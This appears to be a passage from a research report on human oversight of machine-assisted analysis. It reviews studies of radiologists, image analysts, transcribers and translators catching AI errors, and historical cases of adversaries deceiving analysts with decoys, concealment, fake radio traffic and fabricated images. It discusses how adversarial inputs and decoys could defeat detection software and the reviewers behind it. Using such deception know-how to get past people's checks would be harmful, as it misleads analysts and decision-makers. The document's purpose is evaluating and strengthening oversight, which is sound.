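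In a British experiment reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues gave 20 mammogram readers 60 cases along with the software's output, which was wrong for half of the cancers. Another 19 readers saw the same cases without the output. The readers who had the output found fewer cancers, and the gap was widest for cancers that the software had failed to mark correctly. The size of the gap is hard to generalize because the two groups were made up of different people and the software erred far more often than it would in a clinic. The direction of the gap matches Skitka's result, and the participants here were professionals doing their own job.

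Explicit reassurance may do more harm than a missing mark. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists saw a suggested category of suspicion for each mammogram, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The readers were probably easier to sway because choosing between neighbouring categories is a finer judgement than deciding whether a vehicle is present.

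Readers do not always defer in this way. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* used AI as the first of two readers. The second reader, who also saw the image, had roughly twice the odds of reaching the correct decision after a wrong AI opinion as after a wrong human one. However, the AI was prone to false alarms, so the result may reflect readers' ability to reject false alerts more than their ability to notice missing ones.

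### AI-assisted screening since 2025

Three large studies have compared breast screening with and without modern AI, and they differ in how they handle images that the AI rates as low-risk. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany, where radiologists chose whether to use the AI. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women. In *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish team led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot applied both procedures to the same 31,301 women. The Swedish trial's detection and workload figures below come from *European Cancer Prevention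 Organization on cancer screening*.

| Study | Who reads a low-risk image | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without | Change in reading work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Two radiologists, one or both of whom can see a "normal" tag | 6.7 and 5.7 | Not directly measured |
| Sweden | One radiologist instead of two | 6.4 and 5.0 | 44% less |
| Spain | Nobody, under the AI procedure | 7.3 and 6.3 | 63.6% less |

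All three found more cancers with AI. The Swedish trial also counted the cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next appointment or within two years. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign of extra misses. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. So under ordinary conditions, good software can more than make up for any drop in human attention.

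In the German study, radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on images the AI had tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on images with no tag. They found 20 cancers among the 154,891 women whose images were tagged. In the comparison group, where neither reader used the AI viewer, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 women whose images the AI had also rated normal. At that rate, the first group would have had about 36. The shortfall of 16 may be cancers that radiologists overlooked because of the tag, but the numbers are small and the groups were not alike, since some radiologists used the AI viewer to run through the tagged images and switched to other software for the rest.

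Even if the tag led radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the same AI warned them when they had cleared an image that it rated highly suspicious, and these warnings led to 204 diagnoses. Radiologists also had good reason to look quickly at tagged images, since they found cancer in them about 50 times less often than in the group as a whole. An opponent who could make software treat a target as background would benefit from the same habit.

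Another design keeps reviewers from being influenced by what the AI fails to flag. In the British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, people read every mammogram without seeing the AI's output, and the AI could only add cases for a further look. The AI saves the readers no work, but if an adversarial input hid a tumour from it, they would be just as likely to find the tumour as they would without the AI.

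The comparison to intelligence work calls for caution, mainly because radiologists in the German and Swedish studies were given every image. Their attention might have slipped, but they had at least one chance to spot each cancer. An analyst who receives only flagged images is more like the Spanish radiologists under the AI procedure, although those patients also had standard double reading.

### Skill at searching without help

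Relying on software could also make people worse at searching unaided. The best evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI highlights possible growths on live video. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of Polish clinics that had introduced such a system. In procedures done without AI, doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, 28.4% of the time before the system was introduced and 22.4% of the time afterward. Other changes at the clinics between the two periods might explain some of the drop.

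A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they used the AI and in 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, but showed no detectable improvement after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, a drop in odds as large as the Polish one is just outside the range consistent with the Norwegian data, although the two studies counted different growths. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a study of only six people, reports better later performance among doctors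 who had trained with AI.

It is therefore uncertain whether AI erodes this skill, at least over months or a few years. But doctors who use AI still inspect the whole colon, so they keep practising the search, whereas triage can remove that practice entirely. An analyst who spends two years confirming boxes drawn by software gets better at judging them, but may rarely have to find a vehicle that hasn't been marked. Nobody seems to have tested how well she would search by hand if her agency stopped trusting the software.

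### Where the hidden object ends up

How much these results say about a hidden object depends on whether the analyst ever sees the tile that contains it.

An analyst has a fair chance of noticing a target in a tile the machine left unmarked. Students with an aid still noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, and the specialists in Evans and colleagues' clinic found 70% of the cancers. An analyst with a few seconds per tile and much rarer targets would probably do worse. A second look might help considerably with some misses. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, note that people miss 5% to 10% of clearly visible targets in a simple search, largely at random, so missing a target once does not make them more likely to miss it again. A second look helps less when the first analyst missed a target because of a high threshold for reporting one, since a colleague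 who also expects an empty field will tend to dismiss the same faint shape.

The object may instead lie in a tile where the software has marked other things. Radiologists have long worried that finding one abnormality makes a reader stop looking for the next, a tendency that the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls satisfaction of search. However, *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* found no drop in accuracy for a second target in either of its two tests. Having a narrow task may be more dangerous than finding a first target. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* describes an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched chest scans for small nodules, and about 83% of them failed to notice a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of a typical nodule. An analyst whose job is to confirm two boxed trucks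 could similarly overlook an unboxed launcher beside them. But the marked trucks have at least brought her to the tile, and military vehicles there give her a reason to expect more.

An analyst's attention and skill make no difference if triage never forwards the tile. Data from mammography screening show that leaving some images unread can look sensible when nobody is attacking the system. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if no radiologist had read the images tagged "normal", cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read every image, and the reading workload would have fallen by 56.7%. The larger Norwegian study *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* looked at the 70% of examinations that its AI scored lowest. They contained only 1.8% of the cancers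 that radiologists had found at screening, but 34.5% of those found between screenings, some of which may not have been visible on the image.

An agency with similar figures would have good reason to stop opening low-scoring tiles. But the figures describe accidental misses, and the Norwegian researchers could count those only because patients with a missed cancer usually fall ill and return to a doctor. A hidden launcher may stay hidden, so an agency's records can show few misses by its software even while an attack on the software is succeeding.

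## Studies of serving analysts and of people checking transcripts and translations

Most participants in the experiments so far were students, online volunteers or doctors. People who interpret imagery or intercepted messages for a living have more practice and better reasons to be careful, so they may catch more of a machine's errors. Researchers have seldom tested them, and the few studies below involved small groups and no adversary trying to cause errors. These studies give only modest support to the idea that professional experience solves the problem of missed errors.

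### Radar analysts checking a machine's marks

The study closest to the work of an analyst viewing an image with boxes drawn on it is nearly 20 years old. In *An Examination of SAR Image Interpretation Aids*, a report for the US Air Force, Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2008) tested 25 current and former military image analysts. They excluded the results of five who knew too little about radar targets.

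Each analyst went through 72 radar images with 10 to 18 vehicles in each. They had to mark three types of armoured vehicle and ignore trucks and bulldozers. Red ellipses around some vehicles stood in for the output of target-recognition software. The ellipses marked 80% of the real targets, but one ellipse in five surrounded a truck or a bulldozer. Analysts were instructed to examine every vehicle, with or without an ellipse. They had no time limit and spent about four seconds on each vehicle.

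Analysts marked 84% of the targets that had an ellipse and about 40% of the trucks and bulldozers that had one. Overall they found 79% of the targets, which implies that they found about 59% of those the software had missed. For every 100 real targets, the results look like this:

| | Marked by the software | Marked by the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Targets with an ellipse | 80 | 67 |
| Targets without an ellipse | 0 | 12 |
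| Trucks and bulldozers with an ellipse | 20 | 8 |

The conditional catch rate was therefore about 60% for false alarms and much the same for misses. This correction was useful, but the analysts also rejected 13 of the software's 80 correct detections, so they ended up with one target fewer than if they had accepted every ellipse. They also marked some trucks and bulldozers that had no ellipse. The analysts' rates of correct and false marks were similar to the software's, as Setter and colleagues note, so review changed which errors remained more than it changed their number.

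The ellipses seem to have influenced the analysts. They marked 40% of the trucks and bulldozers that had an ellipse and about 27% of all trucks and bulldozers, so they must have marked less than 27% of those without one. But the study had no group without the software, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

One of the checking aids in the experiment also had a weakness that real tools could share. It started from the software's answer, so it wasn't an independent check on that answer. Analysts could click on a vehicle to open a window of reference pictures. If they clicked on a truck that the software had wrongly marked, the first picture showed an armoured vehicle, because the software's label determined which picture came first. The window made no measurable difference to accuracy, and analysts seldom used it once they had some practice.

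Setter and colleagues also tracked the eye movements of nine of the analysts. The analysts looked longer at vehicles with an ellipse than at those without (for trucks and bulldozers, 3.3 seconds against 2.2). They never looked at about 6% of the vehicles and returned to others they had already passed over, even though each image had at most 18 vehicles, there was no time limit, and they had been told to check everything. An analyst may believe that she has examined a whole image when she has not.

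Vehicles in radar images appear as small, often distorted clusters of bright specks, so the analysts could not recognize them as easily as people recognize objects in a sharp photograph. Catch rates would probably be higher for clear photographs. *Using eye tracking metrics and visual saliency maps to assess image utility*, by Matzen, Haass and colleagues, reported striking differences between how professional radar analysts and novices search such images, which is a reason for caution about applying results from either group to the other.

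### Telling real photographs from generated ones

An opponent can also supply a fabricated image. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, tested whether 32 US government analysts could recognise such images. In 2024 each analyst judged 40 pictures of people, about half of them AI-generated, then attended a 30-minute online training session and judged 40 more. The session showed 50 generated and seven real images and explained typical flaws, such as malformed hands, waxy skin and inconsistent shadows. The experiment produced 2,544 judgements.

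Before the training, the analysts were right 72% of the time, according to the paper, close to the score of about 75% for members of the public in an earlier test with a larger set of the same images. Analysts with no experience of digital forensics scored 63% and those with some scored about 74%, but each of these subgroups had only about ten people.

The paper reports that training raised accuracy by 9 percentage points, and that most of the gain came from real photographs, which analysts had been too ready to call fake (a gain of 14 points). The regression behind these figures does not appear to measure the effect of training. One group saw image set A before the session and set B afterwards, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. Let *a* and *b* be the accuracy on each set without training, and *t* the gain from training. The group that started with set A then improves by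 *t* + *b* − *a*, and the group that started with set B by *t* + *a* − *b*. The paper treats the difference between these two improvements as the training effect, but the gain cancels out:

(*t* + *a* − *b*) − (*t* + *b* − *a*) = 2(*a* − *b*)

If the researchers coded the model as they describe it, the 9 points mean only that set A was four or five points easier than set B. The average of the two improvements does equal *t*. Calculated from the published coefficients, it gives these results:

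| Share judged correctly | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 70% | 76% |
| AI-generated images | 78% | 86% |
| Real photographs | 64% | 67% |

On this reading, training helped by five or six points and mostly improved the detection of fakes. The paper's signal detection analysis, which averages over both groups, supports the smaller figures. Sensitivity rose by a statistically significant 0.36. Analysts also became slightly more likely to call an image AI-generated, though that shift could be due to chance. Half an hour of training therefore seems to help analysts tell real images from fakes, but the claim that it mainly made them less suspicious of real photographs is doubtful.

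In practice, wrongly suspecting real images is a larger problem than missing fakes, because fakes made up half of the test images but are far rarer in an analyst's usual material. If 10 of 1,000 images were fake and analysts judged them as they did after training, they would catch eight or nine of the fakes and wrongly suspect about 330 real photographs. An analyst who knew that fakes were rare would raise her threshold for calling an image fake, and would miss more fakes as a result.

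The test provides only limited evidence about analyst review, for several reasons. Analysts had up to 30 minutes for each set of 40 images, with no limit on any single image, and took 27 seconds per image on average. The images were portraits and group scenes, so the flaws analysts learned to spot may not appear in a fabricated satellite image. Analysts judged the images without a software verdict to accept or overrule. Kamali and colleagues did not retest the analysts later, and image generators have improved since 2024, so the analysts may have lost some of the skill, and it may now be less useful.

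### An AI search tool for written reports

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, studied a different task, answering a commander's questions from a collection of documents. The 29 participants were German soldiers on a master's course in intelligence, so most were early in their careers. They had half an hour to work with 50 news articles about the 2017 poison gas attack in Khan Shaykhun, Syria, some of them irrelevant. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions, summarised articles and tagged names and places, while the other 15 had only a keyword search. The study used as its standard the answers of seven experienced analysts, who did the same task without AI or a time limit and took almost four hours on average.

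Participants with AI scored 18.2 points on average, and those without it scored 11.5. The AI group also came closer to the experts' estimates of how likely various statements were to be true. Its advantage was clearest on short factual questions, and the two groups did not differ significantly on questions that needed an argument.

The experiment included two trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the gas attack, and the right answer was none. The AI search gave a wrong answer to both, because it always found some passage that seemed to fit. These questions would have been a good test of whether soldiers check the AI's answers, but Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many copied the wrong ones. The AI group scored higher on all but one of the 21 questions, so it must have done better on at least one of the trick questions.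 Some of its members may have checked the articles, or more of the control group may have run out of time.

The study is good evidence that AI helps people find facts under time pressure, but it is weak evidence about catching errors and weaker still about deception. The articles included conflicting accounts of the attack, since the Syrian, Russian and Iranian governments said that a conventional bomb had hit a rebel store of gas. But the researchers did not plant a false document or measure whether the tool made a false account more persuasive.

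### Why calls and messages are harder to check

Unlike checking a photograph, checking an intercepted call requires someone who knows the language and takes at least as long as the call itself. In *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages* (2025), ten transcribers corrected machine transcripts of Bambara, a West African language. The researchers had 612 hours of speech, which software cut into segments averaging 2.2 seconds. Ten people each listening for six hours a day would need more than ten days to hear all of it once, without making any corrections.

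Errors are also harder to spot for an analyst who has only the translation, because a wrong translation can read perfectly well. An analyst can catch a launcher mislabelled as a fuel truck by opening the photograph, but nothing in the sentence "the meeting is at the mosque" shows that the speaker said "market".

Martindale found in *When Good MT Goes Bad* that early neural machine translation systems were more likely than older statistical ones to produce English that was fluent but wrong. Better systems made fewer such errors. Readers who did not know the source language decided whether to believe a translation mainly by its fluency and, to a lesser extent, by its plausibility. An opponent who wants a false translation to be believed would presumably try to make it both fluent and plausible.

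*An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025) warns that large language models can include translation in a longer series of tasks, where users may not notice it and have even less chance to judge its reliability. An analyst who asks for an English summary of ten foreign-language calls may never see a translation or a transcript.

### People correcting machine transcripts

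People correcting a machine transcript miss many errors even when they can hear the recording and understand the language. *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) summarises earlier studies in which human correction removed 30% to 50% of the errors. At that rate, someone correcting a 500-word call transcript with 50 wrong words would leave 25 to 35 of them.

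This probably overstates the harm, because people tend to correct the errors that matter most for understanding. Some of the research also concerned live captions for deaf and hard-of-hearing readers, where correctors must keep up with speech that can be ten times faster than typing. A linguist who can pause and replay the call should do better. But an opponent can mislead an analyst with a single well-chosen error, such as a wrong town name.

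These figures don't separate errors that change the meaning from harmless ones, so they don't show how often a corrector would fail to fix a false meeting place or a missing "not". People probably correct errors most reliably when the errors make a sentence read oddly. A corrector who skims the text has no reason to stop and listen when a sentence is false but sensible. She has the same protection against altered audio as the listeners in the earlier experiments only if she plays the passage.

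### Readers who do not know the language

*Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people notice wrong translations when they can see the original. At a language museum in Washington, 452 visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker find something she had lost. They read four of her messages in Spanish with an English translation, rated each translation, and chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant. Two of the four translations were wrong.

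In one message the woman wrote in Spanish that she had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the English translation had "write" instead of "stepped on". One picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the other showed handwritten notes on a wall. Only someone who understood the Spanish verb had good reason to choose the floor.

| Knowledge of Spanish | Visitors | Noticed clumsy English | Noticed a changed meaning |
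|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | No | No |
| Some | 353 | Yes | No |
| High | 36 | Yes | Yes |

A "no" in the table means that the group as a whole did not rate faulty translations reliably lower than correct ones, though some people in it may still have noticed the faults. Misleading translations made people with little or no Spanish choose the wrong picture more often, but had no detectable effect on people who knew Spanish well. People with some Spanish matter to an agency because an analyst who has taken a basic language course may feel able to check a translation. In this experiment, that level of knowledge was enough to notice awkward wording but not a change of meaning.

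Visitors learned after each message whether they had picked the right picture. Those who had been misled were more likely to try comparing the Spanish with the English, but this did not help them if they knew little Spanish. Xiao and colleagues conclude that such readers relied on the translations because they had no other way to decide, not because they were confident in them. Warning an analyst about translation errors may therefore make her more anxious without making her better at finding them. The museum game had low stakes, and only 36 people had a high level of Spanish, but it is hard to dispute that a reader cannot compare a translation with a text she does not understand.

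### Analysts who sort messages by translation alone

Martindale and Carpuat (2025), in *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs*, tested 26 serving analysts from a US intelligence agency. The analysts knew little or no Persian but regularly used machine translation to sort foreign text. In their job, they pass relevant documents to human translators and label the rest "nothing to report". The test used 61 comments from Iranian news sites about the war in Ukraine or about Hezbollah and the Islamic State. Analysts decided whether each comment was relevant, whom it concerned, and whether it was favourable or hostile. Two Persian-language analysts supplied the correct answers from the originals.

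The 12 analysts who had a single neural translation answered the three questions with accuracy ranging from 70.5% for judging a comment's attitude to nearly 80% for identifying whom it concerned. Their accuracy on attitude was only 4.8 points lower when the translation was poor than when it was good. The researchers counted any translation with important information missing or wrong as poor, so this difference does not show what happens when a fluent sentence reverses the speaker's meaning.

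Between a fifth and a third of judgements were wrong, even though no adversary was trying to deceive the analysts. The researchers had deliberately included some misleading translations, so everyday error rates may be lower, although most participants said the task was at least as hard as their usual work. The translation systems also predate large language models, and current systems would probably make fewer errors.

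When a bad translation makes an innocent comment look relevant, a human translator sees the original and can correct the error, though some time is wasted. But if the translation makes a relevant comment look innocent, the analyst discards the comment and no translator reads it.

Another 14 analysts saw translations from two different neural systems, and judged relevance significantly better. A reader can take disagreement between the two versions as a sign of a possible error, and agreement as some reason for confidence. Adding a third version from an older dictionary-based system helped analysts identify who the comments were about. These gains depend on the systems making different mistakes. If an opponent has altered a call so that speech-recognition software transcribes the wrong words, every translation system receives the same false transcript, and their agreement would mislead the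 analyst.

### Cloned voices

In all of these cases, a person who understands the original can correct the machine. Voice cloning, in which software imitates a speaker from a short sample, removes much of that advantage. Both the voice-matching software and the linguist could misidentify a cloned voice as a wanted man making a call. A cloned voice is more like a good inflatable tank than an adversarial pattern, because the raw input itself is false.

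In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) measured how convincing such voices are by playing pairs of short recordings to 1,290 untrained listeners, who judged whether both came from the same person. The voices belonged to 100 American public figures. When a pair had two different speakers, they shared a gender, age bracket and broad accent group.

| Recordings in the pair | Answered "same person" |
|---|---|
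| Two parts of one real recording | 91% |
| Two real recordings of one person | 69% |
| A real recording and a clone of that person | 59% |
| Real recordings of two different people | 26% |
| A real recording and a clone of someone else | 27% |

Listeners rejected the clone in 41% of their answers, but they also rejected a genuine second recording in 31%, so few of their rejections of the clone can have been due to something false in it. Their sensitivity, as defined in signal detection theory, was about 1.1 for telling two people apart and only about 0.3 for telling a person from that person's clone.

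People do little better at judging whether a voice is artificial. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners mistook voice clones for the real speaker about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI-generated about 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants correctly classified an average of only six of the 16 scam calls they heard, and their sensitivity was about zero. Participants with phishing training also did poorly.

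*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and finds that many report accuracies between 60% and 80%. Accuracy varies with the software that made the voice, and newer software tends to be more convincing. The lowest figure, 16%, comes from recordings that mix real and fake speech. This is worrying for intelligence work because an opponent could insert one false sentence into a genuine call, and the familiar voice around it would make it more believable.

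Training may help somewhat, since the same review cites evidence that it improves detection. Native speakers also have an advantage, which puts an agency at a disadvantage if its linguists learned the language as adults. A linguist who has listened to the same man for months may know his habits of speech better than any volunteer in these tests. She may also notice that he is discussing a subject he would never raise on the phone. Software that detects fake voices can add another check, but the survey of AI-generated voices cites a large study in which people and detectors tended to fail on the same types of fake, so their errors would be far from independent.

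### Questions without a test on analysts

None of the studies reported here tested analysts against a live opponent who altered the material to deceive the software, the analysts or both. Agencies may have run such exercises in secret, but the public evidence comes from ordinary errors, simulated errors and fabricated pictures.

These studies also leave some simpler questions unanswered. None measured how often working linguists who have both a recording and a machine transcript correct a sentence whose meaning the machine has changed. None measured how often serving analysts recognise a cloned voice, or compared analysts examining ordinary satellite photographs with and without an AI's wrong label. An agency could run all three tests without building an attack. It could plant known errors in a copy of its own material, as Setter and colleagues did with their red ellipses, and count how many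 its analysts correct.

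## Cases in which adversaries deceived human analysts

In real conflicts, opponents have often tried to fool analysts. In most of the cases below, analysts studied photographs or radio traffic without help from AI, so the cases show how human judgement alone copes with deception. They are much harder to interpret than experiments, because nobody controlled what the analysts saw and both sides had reasons to misreport the outcome.

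### India's nuclear tests, 1998

In late 1995 American analysts noticed preparations for a nuclear test in satellite photographs of Pokhran, India's test site in the Rajasthan desert. The US ambassador protested and showed Indian officials some of the photographs as proof. India suspended its preparations. But *Denial and Deception in the Indian Nuclear Test* (Clark, 2021) explains that Indian officials also learned from the photographs which signs the analysts looked for.

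When India prepared again in 1998, it avoided those signs. Crews worked at night and returned heavy equipment to its usual parking places by dawn. They hid the shafts under camouflage nets and the cables under sand and plants. Visiting scientists wore army fatigues to look like maintenance troops from above. *India able to evade satellites* (Diamond, 1998) reports that CIA director George Tenet told lawmakers India had also chosen a season of frequent sandstorms. US officials said that recent satellite pictures had shown nothing unusual.

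A CIA paper of 13 April 1998 suggested that India was not about to change its nuclear weapons policy, although the new governing party had promised voters a change. On 11 May, India set off three nuclear devices almost simultaneously. Seismic stations recorded the explosions, but the US government's own agencies had not warned it. Richelson (2006) helped make the CIA paper public in *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb*.

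David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who reviewed the failure for Tenet, blamed Indian secrecy and American shortcomings about equally. In a news conference transcript published by the Federation of American Scientists (1998), he says that one analyst was regularly assigned to the task and that the agencies collected far more imagery than people could examine, leaving "an awful lot of stuff on the cutting room floor". The unexamined imagery probably included some of the best evidence. A *Time* report excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 1998 Intelligence News* (1998) says that satellite photographs taken six hours before the blasts clearly showed preparations, but the agency responsible was processing pictures of India on a routine schedule. Nobody looked at those photographs in time, so this part of the failure did not depend on Indian deception.

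It is less certain that an analyst would have understood the earlier signs. Jeremiah's team put ten analysts on the material for about five days, and they could begin to piece together hints of a test, but they already knew that one had taken place. Activity at the site had also gone on for years, so an analyst at the time would have had to judge whether the last few days were unusual.

One well-known part of the story is doubtful. Clark says India tried to draw the satellites away from Pokhran by making a minor missile test at Chandipur, more than a thousand miles away, look more important than it was. Jeremiah said he would not give that report much credence. His view probably deserves more weight because he had access to the classified record, while Clark relies on press reports.

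### Serbian decoys in Kosovo, 1999

During NATO's 78-day bombing campaign against Yugoslavia, Serbian forces in Kosovo hid real tanks under trees and in villages and set out fake ones. Some of the fakes were wood and plastic sheeting wrapped in camouflage, according to Business Insider. Thomas (2000) reports in *Kosovo and the Current Myth of Information Superiority* that the Serbs also worked out when reconnaissance aircraft and satellites would pass, let them photograph real vehicles, then replaced the vehicles with dummies. An old tractor with a telephone pole attached could pass for a tank from 15,000 feet.

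NATO's rules provided a human check against such tricks by requiring pilots to identify a target by eye before they attacked. Thomas quotes the head of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, as saying that this was necessary because "we don't trust our identification systems". The pilots therefore saw the raw input, but from a great height and under threat from air defences.

NATO also expected decoys. During the bombing, military sources at its headquarters described cardboard tanks and dummy planes to The Christian Science Monitor for its article *Serbs' bunker history helps them stand up to bombs*. Although General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, later told US senators that his forces could recognise the decoys, pilots had bombed some of them.

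How much real equipment NATO hit is still in dispute. These are the main counts, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* (2000) gives them:

| Count | Tanks and self-propelled guns | Armoured personnel carriers | Artillery and mortars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, June 1999 | 120 | 220 | 450 |
| Serbian military, June 1999 | 13 | 6 | 27 |
| NATO review, September 1999 | 93 | 153 | 389 |
| *Newsweek*, May 2000 | 14 | 18 | 20 |

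Comparing 93 with 14 exaggerates the disagreement. According to a British government answer in Hansard (2000), investigators found 26 wrecks in this category, 14 tanks and 12 self-propelled guns. The comparable figures are therefore the 93 vehicles NATO says it hit and the 26 that investigators later found destroyed.

The 93 came from a review of 181 reported strikes, which The Independent breaks down into 26 wrecks, 67 hits supported by other sources, 19 duplicate reports, 60 strikes that NATO could not confirm and nine decoys. The dispute is mainly about the 67. *True Blue*, whose author had been a consultant to the US Air Force on the campaign, argues that the Serbs removed the damaged vehicles with about a hundred heavy transporters. *Disjointed War*, a study by the research organisation RAND, says that they had few such transporters, that a survey team found no drag marks, and that the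 departing units appeared to be in good order with large amounts of undamaged equipment.

Yugoslavia's own arms-control declarations show its tank holdings falling only from 1,025 to 1,016 that year. The government had reason to hide its losses, and it could have repaired some damaged tanks. Even so, the evidence fits the wartime claims less well than it fits RAND's conclusion that the damage was modest.

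NATO's review counted a hit only if at least one other source supported the pilot's report, but that source could be the aircraft's own video. A video can confirm that a bomb struck the object the pilot aimed at, but a good dummy may look like a real tank on the video too. Two sources provide little protection when both depend on the same view. Photographs from other aircraft and inspections on the ground were better checks.

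None of these figures gives the decoys' success rate. *True Blue* counts 25 decoys among 1,102 validated strikes, while Thomas cites a magazine report of 500 hits on decoys. The two counts may measure different things, since several bombs can hit one decoy. Also, a decoy that fooled both the pilot and the reviewers would appear in the records as a real vehicle. Some errors did not require deception. In a letter to Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Newsweek*'s reporter quotes the survey team's view that other military vehicles, and even civilian ones, had probably been mistaken for tanks or personnel carriers.

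### Decoys in Ukraine since 2022

Decoys still work against an enemy whose drones can watch a target at close range. In August 2022 Ukrainian officials told the *Washington Post* that wooden copies of American HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within a few weeks. Russian drone operators apparently saw what looked like launchers and passed on their positions. An American diplomat said Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS than the United States had sent. The case is weaker evidence than Kosovo, where investigators could inspect the ground, because the missile count comes from the side that built the decoys and the Russian claims could have been propaganda rather than mistakes.

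A Russian measure is closer to an adversarial input, because it could confuse software while leaving the object obvious to a person. In 2023 commercial satellite photographs showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings, though people could still recognise the aircraft. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings made it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. She gave no error rates, and her remark does not establish that the tyres defeated an AI system in use.

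### False radio traffic, 1944

The best-known signals case is from the Second World War, when the Allies tried to convince German commanders that the main invasion would come at Calais rather than Normandy. They placed inflatable tanks, dummy landing craft and fake aircraft in south-east England (Finabel, 2025), and radio operators transmitted the traffic of a largely fictitious army group. The number and location of the transmitters suggested a large force, so German listeners could be misled without reading the messages. German intelligence accepted that the force was real, and commanders kept troops near Calais for weeks after the Normandy landings. Captured German records later showed how far they had believed in the threat of a second invasion, which never came.

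Double agents also sent Germany reports that matched the deceptive radio traffic. Historians who have compared the plan with German records generally give the agents more credit for the deception than the radio operators or the inflatable tanks. The agents' reports and the radio traffic seemed to confirm each other because the Allies had coordinated them. Comparing two kinds of source makes an analyst safer only if the opponent does not control both.

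India used a simpler trick in 1998. Clark says that people at the test range used codewords on the radio, calling one shaft "White House" and another "Taj Mahal". Software could transcribe and translate such a call perfectly, and a linguist who checked the recording would find no error, but she would need to know what the codewords stood for to understand the call.

### Fabricated satellite images in the 2026 Iran war

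Adversaries can now fabricate photographs. *Not Only Missiles and Planes* (Wullman, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes AI-manipulated satellite images, dummy targets and psychological campaigns meant to mislead governments and the public during the war between Israel, the United States and Iran.

The clearest exposed example from that period is a fake picture in a viral post from March 2026. The post falsely claimed that someone had painted aircraft outlines on the ground to attract strikes. The claim was plausible because Russia had painted such outlines on its airfields during the war in Ukraine. *Spotting Fake Satellite Imagery* (2026), by the mapping company Soar Atlas, identified the picture as AI-generated. It advises readers to be cautious if a picture is not credited to a satellite company or shows more detail than commercial satellites normally capture.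 Both signs are useful for now, but a forger could add a false credit and reduce the detail.

There seems to be no public evidence that a fabricated satellite image misled a military analyst in that war. An agency with its own satellites can often photograph the place again, whereas most people who see an image online cannot. Fabricated images can also do harm even if nobody believes them. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) argue in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that generative AI lets every side create lasting doubt about documented reality. An analyst who has seen many fakes may start to reject real photographs too.

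### What helped expose the deceptions

A second kind of sensor helps when the opponent has prepared to deceive only one. India hid its preparations for nuclear tests from satellites but could not hide the explosions from seismometers, although by then it was too late for a warning. A wooden decoy launcher has no hot engine, so an infrared camera may expose it even if it looks real in an ordinary photograph. Opponents can respond by adding a heater, which makes the decoy more expensive and gives them another detail to get right.

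Analysts spotted the Indian preparations in 1995 by comparing pictures over time. In 1998 the crews defeated that check by returning their vehicles to their original positions each morning. Decoy builders have also faked signs of movement. StrategyPage (2024) describes a trailer that pressed tank tracks into the ground behind inflatable tanks to convince photo analysts that the tanks were real. Software that compares two photographs pixel by pixel would detect the new tracks, but not whether a tank or a trailer had made them.

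The best evidence in Kosovo came from investigators on the ground, who visited 429 locations, but they arrived only after the war. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee said that a shortage of human sources had hampered surveillance of India. Ground reports are hardest to get where an agency depends most on satellites and intercepted calls.

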